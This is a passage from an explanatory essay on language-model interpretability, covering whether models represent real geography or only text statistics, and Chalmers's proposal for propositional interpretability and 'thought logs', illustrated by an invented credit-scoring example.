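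Williams makes two other criticisms. First, the experiment counted an answer as right if it named the true country. Both models had only been through pretraining, so he thinks their task was to produce probable text and the experiment should have measured how probable their answers were. Second, the researchers changed only the model's match with real geography. Place names are also related in text, where the names of Japanese cities often appear near one another and near the word "Japan". To show that the model exploits geography, researchers would have to alter its match with these patterns separately and compare the effects.

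### Separating the map from the text

Williams's proposed experiment would do this at a single layer. Researchers would rearrange the activations to match real-world relations more closely or less closely, then do the same for the relations in text. Whichever change affected the model's success more would show which correspondence the model exploits. Success would mean producing probable words or true answers, depending on how the model was trained.

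This works only if the two sets of relations differ somewhere. Williams suggests using countries whose most talked-about city is not the capital. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja".

Work from 2026 makes the rival explanation, that the model relies on patterns in text, look stronger than it did in 2023. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried to predict the coordinates of the same places from static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. These vectors are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear together.

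The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for the places' Wikipedia articles gave 0.79, and Llama-2-7b gave about 0.9 on the same places. Llama-2 was still much more precise, with half of its predictions within about 760 kilometres of the right spot, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors. But knowing only which country each place was in would have given an R² of at least 0.96, so a probe can get a high R² without anything like a detailed map.

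Barenholtz didn't test what the models do with this information, but the study's method could be a starting point. Barenholtz split Llama-2's activations into a part that the static vectors could predict and a remainder. The predictable part made up no more than a third of the variation in the activations, but removing it cut the probe's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Researchers could disturb each part while the model names countries and compare how much its accuracy drops. The result might still be hard to interpret, because the predictable part mostly reflects which country a place is in, and that is a fact about geography as well as about words.

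Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, help to explain why the two are so hard to separate. They start from the assumption that how often two place names, or two months, appear together depends only on how far apart they are:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

P(i) and P(j) are how often each word appears, P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and C(d) depends only on the distance d between the things they name. For example, if C is 1.5 for a gap of one month, then "January" and "February" appear near each other 1.5 times as often as they would by chance, and so do "June" and "July".

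A simple model that learns only from how often words appear together will provably arrange the months in a circle. The theory behind this proof also explains why a linear probe can recover dates and coordinates. Language models show similar shapes. The circle of months can survive even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because many other words also vary with the time of year. Removing a few word pairs is therefore unlikely to stop the text from reflecting the world.

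Language models may represent more than text. Real distances explain patterns in the text, and those patterns could explain why a pretrained model predicts words well. If so, distance explains the model's success only indirectly, and on Shea's account the model's internal states would represent how words are used. But they could represent real distance if the model worked out the geography first and used it to predict words. The case for real distance is also stronger if fine-tuning rewarded the model for correctly saying which of two cities is nearer.

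There is also some evidence that models learn more than how often pairs of tokens appear together. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on speech to children, in which a thing in the surroundings and the spoken word for it had different tokens. Early in training, how well the models predicted the word from the thing depended largely on how often the two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of text. Later improvements followed these counts less closely, though more complicated patterns in the text might still explain them.

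### Beliefs, goals and reasons

Even a successful experiment of this kind would show only that a state represents something like low income or distance. Chalmers thinks people need to know more about AI systems. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system's attitude to the whole thought also matters. A bank would want to know whether its system had the goal of refusing loans to a certain group or believed that the group was often refused them.

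He calls the attempt to find such states propositional interpretability, because philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states "propositional attitudes". He uses that term loosely enough to apply even to a thermostat, so that he can avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds.

The eventual aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. Chalmers also imagines a version that records reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. This is very close to what Lucie asked for. Her entry might record that SmartCredit took her income to be low, with links back to her postcode and forward to the 550.

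Present methods are a long way from this. A probe finds only what researchers have already thought to look for, and sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, not whole thoughts. Neither offers an obvious way to tell a goal from a belief. Chalmers describes some progress by Feng and colleagues, who use probes to find the people and countries mentioned in a text and then to identify which person the model has matched with which country. Such matching hardly matters for SmartCredit, which handles one applicant at a time, but a chatbot reading a letter about Lucie and her neighbour would have to keep track of whose income was low.

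He also discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had acquired a new belief. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed some of the model's answers without giving it a belief that it could use whether a prompt started from the tower or from Rome.

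A thought log would require a theory of content as well as better tools. Chalmers models the problem on a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Nobody could collect all those facts about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything that happens inside a network. They still need a theory to infer the network's attitudes from these facts and any relevant facts about its history and surroundings.

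No complete theory of this kind exists. Most candidates appeal to information or to use, the first two of Harding's criteria. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Appeals to use work better for those, but often leave several contents possible. Shea's approach draws on both, starting with a state's correlations and choosing among them by their contribution to success. Shuffling a state's values, as in the invented example, would help with that choice but would not show whether the state was a belief or a goal.

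Chalmers also considers the objection that externalism makes the project too difficult, since nobody can read a network's surroundings off its activations. One of his replies is to give the interpreter the outside facts as well. Another is to log only "narrow" content, which depends on nothing outside the system. As a compromise, a log could use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

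This compromise would often be good enough. The bank can easily add that a certain input records income, and Lucie can work out the rest. But the two banks in the invented example have identical networks, so their logs of narrow content would also be identical, and Lucie couldn't tell from either log whether it was worth sending a payslip.
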